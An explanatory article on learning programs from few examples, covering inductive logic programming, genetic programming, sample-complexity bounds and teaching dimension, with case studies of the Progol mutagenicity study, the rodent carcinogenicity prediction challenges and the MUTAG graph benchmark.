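# Learning programs from few examples: inductive programming, genetic programming and their limits

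## What it takes to learn a program from a few examples

Inductive programming and genetic programming are branches of machine learning that learn computer programs. A person supplies examples of what the program should do, and the system searches for a short program that does it. An *example* is either an input paired with the desired output, such as the word "machine" and its last letter "e", or a statement labelled true or false, such as a claim that one drug is more active than another. Researchers have used these methods to find chemical rules, fill spreadsheet columns, recover formulas from small tables of measurements and solve visual puzzles. The number of examples ranged from one or two to hundreds, depending on the task.

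Most machine learning today works differently. A *gradient-trained model*, usually a neural network, has a fixed structure and many adjustable numerical parameters. Training starts from more or less arbitrary parameter values. Each step calculates how the model's error on some examples would change if each parameter moved a little, then moves every parameter a short way in the direction that lowers the error. This method, called gradient descent, depends on the error changing smoothly. A slightly different parameter gives a slightly different error, so there is nearly always a direction that lowers it.

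A small change to a program often changes its behaviour drastically. Changing one instruction in a working sorting routine will usually make it crash or return wrong output, and how wrong the output is is a poor guide to how close the routine is to working. A program learner therefore has to propose whole candidates and test them. It builds them from *primitives*, ready-made operations such as "take the first element" or "add", and the set of all programs it can consider is its *program space*. Learning then means searching the program space for a program that fits the examples.

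### The two families

Inductive programming means learning a program from an incomplete specification, usually a few examples. *Deep Knowledge* (Hernández-Orallo, 2013) dates the term to the late 1980s, when it came to cover work with functional languages such as Lisp and logic languages such as Prolog, some of it already twenty years old. The most active branch has been inductive logic programming (ILP), in which the learned program is a set of logical rules. According to the survey *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020), Stephen Muggleton founded the field in 1991, drawing on Gordon Plotkin's 1971 theory of generalisation and Ehud Shapiro's 1983 work on inducing Prolog programs. Many ILP systems search by making a candidate rule more general or more specific, step by step. Another branch, programming by example, serves people who do not write code. The user shows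 a few input-output pairs, and the system writes the program.

Genetic programming searches by a method modelled on biological evolution, repeatedly varying a population of programs and keeping the better ones. John Koza proposed it in the early 1990s and gave it its standard form in a 1992 book. Besides the primitives, the user has to supply only a way to score candidate programs, so the method also suits tasks with no single right output, such as playing a game well. The line between genetic and inductive programming is not sharp. Hernández-Orallo defines inductive programming by the language of the learned program, allows any search method, and includes genetic programming among the methods that qualify.

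### A toy task

Suppose a user wants a program that takes a list of numbers and returns one number, and gives a single example: [3, 1, 7] → 7. "Return the last element", "return the largest element" and "return the third element" all fit. The user then adds a second example, [5, 2] → 2. The largest element is now 5 and there is no third element, so of these three programs only "return the last element" still fits.

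But other programs fit both examples too. One returns the last prime number in the list, since 7 and 2 are both prime. Another is a lookup table that returns 7 for [3, 1, 7], 2 for [5, 2], and 0 for any other input. Kanade (2017) gives the general form of this table in *Consistent Learners, Occam's Razor* and points out its flaw, that the "explanation" of the data is as long as the data. More examples don't rule out lookup tables, because a table with a line added for each new example will still fit. Examples alone can therefore never single out a program, and the learner needs some other basis for choosing among those that fit.

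*Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer one hypothesis to another that fits the examples equally well. The usage goes back to Tom Mitchell, whose 1980 definition, quoted by Gordon and desJardins, is "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. The word "bias" is not pejorative here. A learner without bias could repeat the examples it had seen but could do nothing with a new input.

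One way to build in a bias is to leave programs out of the space. A *domain-specific language* (DSL) is a small programming language designed for one kind of task. Its primitives and the ways of combining them determine the program space. If the DSL for the toy task has no test for primes and no way to mention a particular list, the space contains neither "last prime" nor the lookup table, and the two examples leave only one of the candidates considered so far. In ILP the user also supplies *background knowledge*, the facts and relations that learned programs may use. Cropper and Dumančić describe nearly the same toy task with words as the lists. The examples are "machine" → e, "learning" → g and "algorithm" → m, and the background knowledge consists of three relations: whether a list is empty, what its head is (the first element) and what its tail is (everything after the head). From these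 an ILP system can build two rules. B is the last element of A if B is the head of A and the tail of A is empty; and B is the last element of A if B is the last element of the tail of A. Because the second rule uses the relation it helps define, the program works on words of any length.

Leaving programs out risks excluding the one the user wants. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) observed in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning* that a badly chosen language can make the right concept impossible to describe, and so impossible to learn. If the user wanted the last prime, the DSL above cannot express that program, however many examples the user provides.

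A less restrictive alternative is to keep the space large and rank the programs in it, usually with shorter ones first. A common measure is *description length*, the number of bits needed to write down a program and the errors it makes on the data. With 20 primitives to choose from, each one takes log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits. If "last" and "keep the primes" are both primitives, the program "last" takes 4.3 bits and "keep the primes, then take the last" takes 8.6, while the lookup table gets longer with every example. Because errors also count, a short program that misses one noisy measurement out of a hundred can rank ahead of a long one that fits all hundred.

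The preference for shorter programs does not always single out one program. "Last" and "largest" both fit the first example and could both be single primitives, equally short, so only the second example separates them. The preference also depends on which primitives the language has. In a language with head, tail and "empty" but no "last", the program for "last" takes two rules and a recursion. A designer who made "last prime" a primitive would have made it the simpler hypothesis. A program's length therefore depends on a language that somebody chose, generally with the task in mind.

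### How many examples are enough

The question of how many examples suffice has a clean answer when the program space H is finite, with |H| programs, and the examples are random. The answer assumes that some program in H is exactly right, that the example inputs come independently from a fixed source, and that new inputs will come from the same source. It also depends on two tolerances set by the user. The tolerated error rate is ε (epsilon), so ε = 0.1 allows the learned program to be wrong on one new input in ten. The tolerated chance that the examples are unrepresentative and the learner ends up with a program whose error rate exceeds ε is δ (delta).

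The derivation, which Kanade gives in full, takes a few lines. Call a program bad if it is wrong on a fraction ε or more of inputs. A given bad program gets one random example right with probability at most 1 − ε, and all of m independent examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad programs, so the probability that at least one of them fits all m examples is at most |H| · e^(−εm). Require this to be no more than δ, take logarithms, and the result is

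m ≥ (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, any program in H that fits all of that many examples is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new inputs. This holds regardless of how the learner found the program.

The result comes from Anselm Blumer and colleagues, whose article *Occam's razor* (1987) connected simplicity to the theory of learnability that Leslie Valiant began in 1984. Littlestone and Warmuth (1986), in *Relating Data Compression and Learnability*, credit Blumer and colleagues with a version that has 2/ε in place of 1/ε. Under that original statement, the numbers below would double but grow at the same rate.

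Suppose a DSL has 20 primitives and a program of length L is a string of L primitives, so that |H| = 20^L. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) and ln 20 are both about 3.0, so each additional primitive adds about 30 examples. It also multiplies the number of programs by 20.

| Length of program | Programs in the space | Random examples that suffice | Time to try every program at a million a second |
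|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.2 million | about 180 | about 3 seconds |
| 10 | about 10 trillion | about 330 | 119 days |
| 20 | about 10²⁶ | about 630 | about 3 trillion years |

The number of examples needed grows linearly with the length of the program, while the search time grows exponentially. Going from 5 primitives to 20 multiplies the examples by three and a half but lengthens the search from seconds to more than two hundred times the age of the universe. Even a computer a million times faster would add fewer than five primitives to the length of program that exhaustive search can find.

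A learner can benefit without finding the shortest program. The chapter *Occam's Razor* in the textbook by Kearns and Vazirani shows that it is enough for the length of the hypothesis to grow more slowly than the number of examples m, roughly as m^β for some β below 1. The lookup table has β = 1, and as β approaches 1 the required number of examples goes to infinity. So in this theory, learning amounts to compressing the data at least somewhat. In 1989, Blumer and colleagues left open whether the converse holds, that is, whether everything learnable is compressible. According to *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (2023), Board and Pitt later proved that it does for classes of concepts to which one can add lists of exceptions.

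### What the search costs, and what can be traded for it

The figures in the last column are a worst case, since no serious system tries every string of primitives. Many different programs compute the same function (sorting a list twice gives the same result as sorting it once). Ferri, Garigliotti and colleagues (2024) stress how strongly this redundancy affects the search space, because it can be hard to tell which programs are equivalent. Duplicates need not raise the sample bound, since |H| can count distinct functions, but they do lengthen the search unless the system recognises them before running them.

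The largest reductions in search time and sample size come from the choice of primitives. If the target program has length 10 in a language of 20 primitives, adding a 21st that shortens it to length 5 cuts the search from 119 days to about 4 seconds and the sample bound from 330 to about 180. Adding twenty primitives that do not help, however, makes a search at length 5 take 32 times as long. Hernández-Orallo makes the same point about background knowledge. A learner that lacks the key auxiliary concepts has to invent them, which is very hard, and a learner that has too many has to choose among them. He estimates that the work of finding a hypothesis of size |h| with background knowledge of size |B| is on the order of (|h|·|B|)^|h|. Because the exponent is the size of the hypothesis, he concludes that induction is tractable only when the hypothesis is very small.

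More examples can also make the search easier. Kanade gives the example of rules over yes-or-no features that consist of three "and" clauses joined by "or". Finding such a rule that fits the examples is NP-complete, so no known method avoids explosive growth in running time in the worst case. Every such rule can be rewritten as many three-way "or" clauses joined by "and", and a rule in that form is easy to fit. But there are far more rules of the second form, so for 20 features, with ε and δ as before, the bound rises from about 860 examples to about 440,000. Kanade leaves open whether a fast method could work with fewer.

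Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* that gradient descent makes a similar trade-off. (ERM, empirical risk minimisation, means picking the hypothesis with the fewest errors on the examples.) They test this on parity, where the program looks at a hidden subset of k positions in a string of bits and the label depends on whether the number of 1s there is even or odd. If there are N possible subsets, the number of examples search needs grows only with the logarithm of N, though the number of candidates it may have to try grows as a power of N. For a standard form of gradient descent with b bits of numerical precision, they prove that reaching even a 25% error rate takes on the order of √N/2^b fresh examples. Parity is hard for gradient descent because a candidate that includes only nine of ten hidden positions predicts no better than a coin toss, so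 there is no slope to follow.

The experiments match the theory. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 hidden positions from 100 bits. Any two different parities disagree on half of all inputs, which makes them unusually easy to tell apart. By the counting argument above, 49 random examples are enough for a 95% chance that only the right subset still fits. A neural network with 75 million parameters, trained on 100,000 examples, fitted all of them but scored 50.7% on new ones. Singhal and colleagues also gave 100 examples to a large language model (LLM), a gradient-trained model of text and code, and had it propose up to five Python programs. They kept the program with the fewest errors on another 100 examples. When the LLM was GPT-5-Thinking, the chosen program was right on every test input.

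The model succeeded only when it could run code while thinking; without that, it scored 50.4%. Large open models in the same role also stayed near chance. A genetic algorithm, one of the comparison methods, reached 54%, so evolutionary search needs partial credit too. Theorists study the parity family because it is hard for gradient methods. On five ordinary tabular datasets in the same paper, program search did only about as well as standard learners. On one, where the task was to predict income from census-type data, it scored 75.8%, against 77.7% for the best rival. Program search seems to need fewer examples only on tasks with a short exact rule behind them.

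Gradient-trained models can also succeed outside the range of their training data, though not all do. Cropper and Dumančić repeat an observation from the 2010s that networks trained to add 10-digit numbers cope with 20 digits but break down at 100. Mohsenvand's *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) describes a network trained to pick the highest-priority item from sets of at most 16, which is right on at least 99.95% of sets of up to 16,384. Its design forces it to work by exact comparisons, which is again an inductive bias that a person supplied, this time through the architecture of a network instead of the grammar of a language.

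### Why one to five examples can be enough

The sample bound gives 180 examples for programs of length 5. Yet Cropper and Dumančić write that ILP often learns from a single example, and the toy task took two. The bound cannot explain learning from so few examples. With m = 5 examples, it guarantees only that the error rate ε is at most 3.6 for programs of this length, and no error rate can exceed 1.

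A better proof would not close the gap. Consider a space of two programs that disagree on one input in ten. To have a 95% chance of seeing the difference in at least one random example, the learner needs 29 examples, because the chance of missing it in 28 is 0.9^28, slightly more than 5%. More generally, *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* (Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues) proves that in the worst case the number of random examples must grow at least in proportion to (1/ε) ln(1/δ) + d/ε, where d, the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, is the largest number of inputs that the programs in the space can label in every possible way. So when one to five examples are enough, some assumption behind the bound must have failed in a way that helps the learner.

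One such assumption is that the wrong programs are nearly right. The derivation allows for wrong programs that err on barely more than a fraction ε of inputs, but they often err on many more. On random lists of ten different numbers, for example, "last" and "largest" disagree nine times out of ten. If every wrong program of length 5 erred that often, 8 random examples would be enough instead of 180. A wrong program often gets a true-or-false label right by luck but rarely a whole word or picture, so an example with a rich output eliminates far more candidates.

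The bound also treats all programs in the space alike. Despite its name, its proof relies on how many programs there are, not on how simple they are. Daniel Herrmann made this point in 2020 with an "Anti-Occam" algorithm that considers only the most complex hypotheses. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* discusses this algorithm. A set of 3.2 million very long programs, if it contains the right one, has the same guarantee as the 3.2 million programs of length 5. Sterkenburg's *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) reaches the related conclusion that the guarantees favour simpler classes of hypotheses but hold only relative to the class that the learner starts from.

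A preference among programs enters the bound if the derivation divides the risk δ unevenly. Each program gets a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and a share of δ in proportion to that weight. The term ln |H| then becomes the logarithm of 1 divided by the weight of the right program. Singhal and colleagues use a bound of this form, in which the required number of examples depends on the length of the right program, and programs in the space can be any length. If the learner's preferences match the task so well that the right program carries a tenth of the total weight, the bound drops to 53 examples, whatever the size of the space. This is far fewer than 180 or 630, but still many more than five. Even a perfect preference leaves the term (1/ε) ln(1/δ), which is 30 with these settings, because random examples may miss the inputs that matter.

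A helpful person chooses examples deliberately. The user who added [5, 2] → 2 picked a short list that ends in its smaller number, which ruled out both rivals at once. *On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) defines the *teaching dimension* of a space of programs as the number of examples a teacher needs to single out the program that needs the most. The examples must rule out every other program in the space, so that any learner that fits them must succeed. This requirement keeps the teacher and learner from relying on an agreed code in which the choice of examples identifies the program.

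Choosing examples well can greatly reduce the number needed to learn a rule that requires certain features to be present or absent. *Mixed Initiative Active Learning* (2011) illustrates this with Goldman and Kearns's result that the teaching dimension for such rules is the smaller of r + 2 and n + 1, where n is the number of features and r is the number of relevant ones. The teacher first shows two positive examples that agree on the relevant features and differ on all the others, which proves the others irrelevant. The teacher then shows r negative examples, each breaking exactly one requirement, which proves that every requirement is needed. For a rule with 3 relevant features out of 20, these 5 examples identify the rule exactly, whereas the bound for random examples is 250 for only 90% accuracy.

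Goldman and Kearns also found that even an excellent teacher may need to show every possible input if the learner has no preference among programs. Suppose a space contains "return the last element" and, for every possible list, a variant that returns 0 on that list and the last element on all others. To single out the plain program, the teacher must rule out each variant separately, which takes one example for every list. Without the plain program in the space, each remaining program would need only one example, its own exception. Any language that can express such exceptions contains spaces like this. A learner that tries short programs first avoids the problem, because the plain program is shorter than all its variants, and finds it from two or three well-chosen examples. The choice of examples still matters, since even a learner with an excellent preference needs about 30 if they are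 random.

*The Teaching Size*, by Telle, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, pairs a learner with a teacher for a complete programming language. The learner goes through programs in order of length, and alphabetically within each length, and returns the first that fits the examples. The teacher knows this order. The paper measures the size of the examples instead of counting them, because one enormous example can replace many small ones and is hardly easier to provide. A program's *teaching size* is the number of bits needed to write down the smallest set of examples that leads the learner to it.

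The language, P3, has seven instructions and works on strings of 0s and 1s. One 11-instruction program in the paper moves the first symbol of a string to the end. The examples 0100 → 1000 and 10010 → 00101 are enough to teach it. One example would not be enough, because two shorter programs also drop the first symbol, but one always appends 0 and the other always appends 1, so one of them gives the right output on any single example. The sample bound, applied to all strings of up to 11 P3 instructions, gives about 246 random examples for the same program.

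Telle and colleagues then worked through all 17,252 usable sets of examples with at most seven symbols in total. These singled out 5,062 different programs. One input-output pair was enough for 663 of them, two pairs for 2,563, three for 1,689 and four for 147. These numbers of pairs are small partly because the seven-symbol cap excluded any program that needs longer examples. A more informative result is that, with an efficient encoding, the examples almost always took fewer bits than the program they identified. This is possible because the learner's ordering of programs already contains much of the information, so the examples only have to identify a position in it.

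Unlike this teacher, real users do not know the learner's order of preference, and they choose examples that seem informative to a person. Whether two or three of these are enough depends on how well the language's designer has anticipated what people are likely to mean. If the match is poor, the learner either needs more examples or produces a wrong program that fits all the examples given.

Good examples and a good ordering reduce what the user has to provide, but they don't shorten the search by themselves. A learner that simply follows the ordering still has to go through every candidate ahead of the right program. For the 11-instruction program in P3, that means about 330 million shorter strings. The learner can discard some of them without running them, because their brackets don't match or they contain no print instruction.

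## Predicting which molecules cause mutations: logical rules from 188 compounds

In the mid-1990s Ross King, Stephen Muggleton, Ashwin Srinivasan and Michael Sternberg used ILP to predict which chemicals cause mutations. This problem was much messier than finding the last element of a list. The labels came from laboratory measurements, nobody knew whether a short rule existed, and each example had only a yes-or-no label, which a wrong rule can often match by luck. They therefore used a couple of hundred examples instead of two or three.

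The examples were nitroaromatic compounds, ring-shaped molecules that carry a nitro group (one nitrogen atom with two oxygens). In *Theories for mutagenicity*, Srinivasan, Muggleton and colleagues (1996) note that these compounds occur in car exhaust and in the manufacture of thousands of industrial chemicals, and that highly mutagenic ones have turned out to cause cancer. The usual measure of mutagenicity is the Ames test, which exposes *Salmonella* bacteria to a compound and counts the mutants. The test does not work for compounds that poison the bacteria, such as antibiotics, so predicting mutagenicity from structure alone would be useful.

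A 1991 article by A. K. Debnath and colleagues supplied measurements for 230 compounds. Debnath's team had fitted a linear regression, which predicted mutagenicity as a weighted sum of four variables. Two were physical quantities, the compound's hydrophobicity (how strongly it prefers an oily solvent to water) and its LUMO energy (a quantum-mechanical quantity related to how readily the molecule accepts an electron). The other two were yes-or-no flags that the chemists devised for these particular compounds. One marked molecules with three or more fused rings, and the other marked five compounds called acenthrylenes, which were "much less active than expected for some unknown reason".

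The chemists used the 188 compounds that suited regression and left out the other 42. The ILP team kept the two groups separate to avoid a bias against regression. They also simplified the task by counting a compound as active if the logarithm of its mutagenicity was above zero, and as inactive otherwise. By this definition, 125 of the 188 were active, but only 13 of the 42.

### Why a molecule does not fit in a table

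Regression needs a table with one row per compound and the same columns for every row. Blockeel, De Raedt and colleagues (2000), in *Scaling Up Inductive Logic Programming by Learning From Interpretations*, explain why molecules fit this format badly. Molecules differ in size, so a row that stored every atom with its properties would need an indefinite number of columns. Atoms are also numbered arbitrarily, so a column for "the element of atom 1" would not describe corresponding atoms in different molecules. A chemist can add summary columns, such as the flag for fused rings, but has to guess beforehand which features matter.

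A table works well enough when all the molecules share a template, but the nitroaromatics had no common one. In an earlier ILP study of drugs, every compound was a variant of one template with three positions to fill, and Srinivasan and colleagues concede that a table could have expressed most of the resulting rules.

ILP avoids the table by describing each molecule with as many facts as it needs. Imperial College London's *Predicting mutagenicity*, a web page that documents the data, gives this one for a carbon atom:

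atm(127, 127_1, c, 22, 0.191)

One fact records that atom 1 of compound 127 is a carbon of type 22 (an aromatic carbon) with a partial electric charge of 0.191. Each bond has its own fact, which gives the two atoms and the bond type. One such fact records that an aromatic bond (type 7) joins atoms 1 and 6 of the same compound. The commercial modelling program QUANTA assigned the types and charges, using 233 atom types and 8 bond types. Describing the 230 compounds took 12,203 facts, about 53 each.

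A rule can then refer to "some atom" and "some other atom bonded to it" without specifying their numbers. The team also defined larger structures, such as a benzene ring, which is a closed loop of six carbons joined by aromatic bonds. Other definitions covered nitro and methyl groups, five-membered rings and the three ways in which three benzene rings can join. The definitions added 1,433 facts. This hand-supplied knowledge was elementary chemistry, whereas the two flags were a response to how these compounds had behaved.

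### How Progol finds a rule

The team's ILP system was Progol, which Muggleton (1995), in *Inverse Entailment and Progol*, presents as a way of running deduction backwards. Write B for the background knowledge, E for one positive example and H for the rule to find. The rule has to explain the example, so B and H together must imply E:

B ∧ H ⊨ E

Here ∧ means "and", and ⊨ means "logically implies". By an elementary law of logic, the same requirement can take another form, with ¬ for "not":

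B ∧ ¬E ⊨ ¬H

The second form is useful because both terms on its left are known. Progol can assume that the example is false, deduce everything that follows, and turn the result back into a rule. Muggleton calls this *inverse entailment*. The rule it produces, the *bottom clause*, is the most specific one that explains the example.

In one of Muggleton's small illustrations, the background knowledge is that dogs are pets and pets are animals, and the example is that a dog is nice. If the example were false, there would be a dog that is not nice, and it would also be a pet and an animal. Negating that statement gives the rule "X is nice if X is a dog, X is a pet and X is an animal". Dropping conditions produces more general rules, such as "all pets are nice" and, with no conditions left, "everything is nice". The rule worth learning lies somewhere between the most specific of these rules and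 the most general.

Progol picks one active compound and builds a bottom clause that lists what the background knowledge implies about it: its atoms, bonds, charges, rings and energies, with variables in place of the names. This list could be endless, so the user limits it with *mode declarations*. These specify which relations a rule may use, and which of their arguments must be variables and which constants. The user also limits how many links away from the compound a rule may reach. In the mutagenesis study, the limit was two.

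Progol then searches from general rules to specific ones. It starts with "every compound is active" and adds conditions from the bottom clause. The chosen compound satisfies every rule built this way, so Progol never tries conditions that this compound fails. The study allowed rules of at most four literals, counting the conclusion and each condition as one literal. If a bottom clause has 100 conditions, there are about 167,000 ways to choose up to three of them, and somewhat more possible rules because conditions can share variables in different ways. A computer can search that many, but Muggleton writes that the limits must stay small for the search to be practical.

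A rule's score is its compression, the number of literals it saves. Suppose a rule has a conclusion and two conditions, and covers 20 active compounds. It replaces 20 facts of the form "this compound is active" with three literals, which saves 17. Adding a condition makes a rule one literal longer and can never make it cover more compounds, so no extension of this rule can save more than 16. If the search has already found a rule that saves 18, it can skip all the extensions. With this pruning, Progol is certain to find the best-scoring rule among those it can reach. It cannot reach every rule. Muggleton shows that the order of conditions in the bottom clause can put a recursive definition of multiplication out of reach. To allow for noise, the mutagenesis study let each rule cover up to five inactive compounds.

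Once Progol finds the best rule, it removes the active compounds the rule covers, picks one of the rest and starts again. It stops when no further rule would compress the data. The finished theory is a list of rules, and a compound counts as active if at least one of them applies.

One of the findings concerns the five acenthrylenes. In the notation of the study it amounts to

active(A) ← lumo(A, E), E ≤ −1.145, ring_size_5(A, R)

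The rule classifies compound A as active if its LUMO energy E is at most −1.145 and it has a five-membered ring R. All five acenthrylenes meet these conditions, so Progol could classify them without the flag the chemists had made for them. This explains less than Srinivasan and colleagues suggest. The chemists were puzzled that the acenthrylenes were less active than expected, and a rule learned from labels that record only "active" or "inactive" cannot explain that.

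### The rules against regression and neural networks

The team compared Progol with linear regression, a small neural network and a decision tree, which classifies by a sequence of yes-or-no tests on the columns. For the 188 compounds, they used ten-fold cross-validation, dividing the compounds into ten parts and predicting each part with a model trained on the other nine. For the other 42, they held out one compound at a time. They gave every method each compound's hydrophobicity and LUMO energy.

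| Method | 188 compounds | 42 compounds |
|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the commoner class | 66% | 69% |
| Linear regression, without the two flags | 85% | 67% |
| Linear regression, with the flags | 89% | 67% |
| Neural network, without the flags | 86% | 64% |
| Neural network, with the flags | 89% | 69% |
| Decision tree, without the flags | 82% | 83% |
| Decision tree, with the flags | 88% | 83% |
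| Progol, atoms and bonds | 82% | 83% |
| Progol, atoms, bonds, rings and groups | 88% | 83% |

On the 188 compounds, Progol was no more accurate than the three methods that had the flags. Given only atoms and bonds, it was clearly worse than all three, and adding definitions of rings and groups made it about equal. It was two to six percentage points more accurate than rivals without the flags, but the standard errors are two to three points, so this is weak evidence of higher accuracy. The results are stronger evidence that textbook chemistry can replace the flags, which were devised with these same compounds in mind.

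The errors overlapped heavily. Regression, the neural network, the decision tree and the better version of Progol all classified the same 153 of the 188 compounds correctly and misclassified the same nine. Some compounds seem to be hard for any method to classify using this kind of information.

The rules did better on the 42 remaining compounds. Progol classified 35 correctly and regression 28. Progol was right about seven compounds that regression got wrong, and regression was right about none that Progol got wrong, a result that would happen by chance about once in 128 times. The neural network did no better than always choosing the more common class. But chemists had set these compounds aside because regression did not fit them, so the comparison is biased against regression. A bigger problem for the case for ILP is that the decision tree matched Progol's 83% using only two columns, hydrophobicity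 and LUMO energy, so high accuracy on this group did not require any knowledge of atoms and bonds.

Progol produced a new piece of chemistry, which the tree could not do. Its theory for the 42 compounds was a single rule describing a five-membered aromatic ring with a conjugated double bond (one placed so that its electrons interact with those of the ring). Srinivasan and colleagues call this a new *structural alert*, a fragment that chemists treat as a sign of danger. They suggest that the double bond stabilises the ring and gives the compound more time to reach its target in the cell. They had set out to test whether ILP would "significantly outperform" methods with fixed columns on structural data, and concluded that, with modest background knowledge, it performs comparably.

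Progol also needed a lot of computation. Blockeel and colleagues point out that checking a rule against one row of a table is trivial, whereas checking a rule in ILP means answering a database query or even proving a theorem, and in systems like Progol each check may involve the entire data set. Their system, Tilde, treats each example as a small separate database. This makes it less expressive, and it can't handle recursive definitions. But it could process about 100,000 examples, with running time that grew linearly with their number.

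### Predicting cancer in rats and mice

Cross-validation uses results that are already public, so researchers can keep adjusting a method until it does well. The US National Toxicology Program, which runs long experiments to find out whether chemicals cause cancer in rodents, offered a stricter test by inviting predictions for compounds whose experiments were still under way. In 1997 *The Predictive Toxicology Evaluation Challenge*, by Srinivasan, King and colleagues, presented the problem to AI researchers, with Progol's results as a benchmark.

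The first round, with 39 compounds, was already over, so Progol's score on it was not a true forecast. The team left those compounds out and trained Progol on the rest of a database of 330. Progol produced 18 rules from about 18,300 facts about atoms and bonds, along with Ames test results and structural alerts compiled by experts. The rules were right for 64% of the 39 compounds. The chemist John Ashby had scored 77% with the help of short-term tests on rodents. None of the six other methods that did without those tests did better than Progol, but this is a small achievement. Since 22 of the 39 compounds were carcinogens, calling every compound a carcinogen would have scored 56%, with 22 correct compared with Progol's 25.

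Progol did make real forecasts for the second round of 30 compounds. It was correct on seven of the 13 compounds that had provisional results. Most of the chemists and other programs did no better.

The 1997 challenge drew nine valid entries, most of them from ILP researchers. Srinivasan, King and Bristol, in *An assessment of submissions made to the Predictive Toxicology Evaluation Challenge*, compared them in 1999 with nine models that relied on expert toxicologists. Seven of the machine-learning entries were at least as accurate as calling every compound a carcinogen, compared with three of the expert models. The comparison used only 18 compounds, and some results were public before the entries closed, so the organisers had to trust that nobody had used them. Douglas Bristol, the toxicologist among the three, judged whether the models would be useful to the profession, and his verdict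 was "not yet". Even the most symbolic models took considerable effort to interpret because nobody had put them into terms that toxicologists use, although readability is the usual argument for logical rules.

A larger sequel followed in 2000 and 2001. According to the announcement in KDnuggets (2000), the organisers wanted bigger databases and separate models for each sex and species. This time entrants could use only chemical structure, not biological test results. In *Statistical evaluation of the Predictive Toxicology Challenge 2000–2001*, Toivonen, Srinivasan and colleagues (2003) analysed 111 models from 14 groups on a test set of 185 compounds. Five models beat random guessing at the 5% significance level, but five or six would be expected to do so if all 111 guessed at random.

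As a group, the 111 models did about as well as random guesses, but Toivonen and colleagues argue that the best few had learned something. The leading model, for cancer in female mice, correctly flagged 6 of 21 carcinogens and wrongly flagged 3 of 84 harmless compounds, though it gave no prediction for the other 80. Correcting for the number of models tried raises its significance level from 0.002 to 0.2, though this correction is too severe because the models were not independent.

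The task itself was part of the difficulty. The mutagenesis study covered one chemical family and one strain of bacteria, while the cancer data covered industrial chemicals, pollutants and medicines, and the outcome depended on a whole animal. The test compounds in the sequel were mainly medicines and tended to be larger than the training compounds. Toivonen and colleagues looked for an effect of this mismatch and found none. Accuracy was generally below 70% even in cross-validation within the training data.

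### The 188 compounds as a benchmark

Computer scientists later reused the compounds that suited regression as a data set called MUTAG. They needed small data sets to test methods that work on graphs, which are sets of points with links between them, and a molecule is a natural example of a graph. *Literature Review* (2022), a survey of graph kernels in chemistry, lists MUTAG among the field's common data sets, together with data from the toxicology challenge of 2000 and 2001. A graph kernel is a formula that measures how similar two graphs are, for instance by counting the fragments they share. A standard classifier can then work from these similarities instead of a table of columns.

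Graph neural networks came later and are trained by gradient descent. Each atom starts with a list of numbers that encodes its element. Each layer updates every atom's list using the lists of its neighbours, so after three layers an atom's list reflects the structure up to three bonds away. The network then adds up the lists of all the atoms, which works for a molecule of any size and does not depend on how the atoms are numbered. This solves the table problem without using logic, and training replaces the handwritten definitions of rings.

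Accuracy on MUTAG can be misleading when the test set is unbalanced. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026), which aims to explain what networks do rather than to set accuracy records, describes a three-layer network trained on 108 of the compounds, half of them mutagenic, and tested on the other 80. MUTAG has 125 active and 63 inactive compounds, so the test set had 71 active and 9 inactive ones, and labelling every compound mutagenic would have scored 89%. The network scored 85.00%, or 68 of 80. Although this is close to the 88% and 89% of the 1990s, it is little evidence of how well the network learned.

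Even with a balanced test set, 80 compounds would not be enough to compare good methods. A score of 68 out of 80 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 76% to 91%. In ten-fold cross-validation, each part has 18 or 19 compounds, so a single compound changes the score for that part by more than five points. *Graph Neural Networks with Adaptive Readouts* (2022) reports results for five types of network on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One type scored 0.71 with a standard deviation of 0.23, so scores within one standard deviation run from guessing to nearly perfect. Another scored 0.91 with a standard deviation of 0.07. MUTAG is large enough to detect a gap of that size, but not the gaps of one or two points that often separate one new method from the last. Telling an accuracy of 89% from one of 91% takes about 1,700 compounds for each method if the test sets are separate.

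*No Metric to Rule Them All* (2025), an evaluation of graph data sets, found the molecules in MUTAG reasonably diverse for such a small collection, but said only that it might be a good benchmark "given a different task". *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) uses the name "Mutag" for a larger set of 4,337 molecules, and treats a nitro group on a benzene ring as the only fragment that separates its two classes. The presence of a nitro group cannot separate the classes in the original set, because all 188 compounds have one.

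Chemists now have far more data for making these predictions. *From QSAR to deep learning* describes a shift from structural alerts and hand-chosen descriptors towards automatic encodings of molecules, graphs and deep networks. In *A Comparison of Nine Machine Learning Mutagenicity Models*, Helma, Schöning and colleagues (2021) trained several kinds of model, including neural networks, on 8,290 compounds with *Salmonella* results. All of them were between 80% and 85% accurate in cross-validation. Different laboratories testing the same compound agree about as often, so the labels leave little room for a better score.

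## Learning recursive rules from a handful of examples

A rule about molecules can describe one fixed pattern, such as a five-membered ring. A program for lists or text usually has to work on inputs of any length, and ILP's normal way of achieving this is recursion, in which a rule uses the relation it helps to define. In logical notation, the program for the last element of a list starts with a rule for one-element lists, whose tail is empty:

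last(A, B) ← head(A, B), tail(A, C), empty(C)

A second, recursive rule looks for the last element of a longer list in its tail:

last(A, B) ← tail(A, C), last(C, B)

Given [3, 1, 7], the recursive rule passes on [1, 7] and then [7], for which the first rule returns 7. The same seven literals also work for a list of a thousand elements. In a second survey, *Inductive logic programming at 30*, Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues (2022) point out that a learner without recursion needs a separate rule for each list length, and that most systems would need examples of each length to learn those rules. Recursion therefore keeps the right program short, which makes it easier to learn from few examples.

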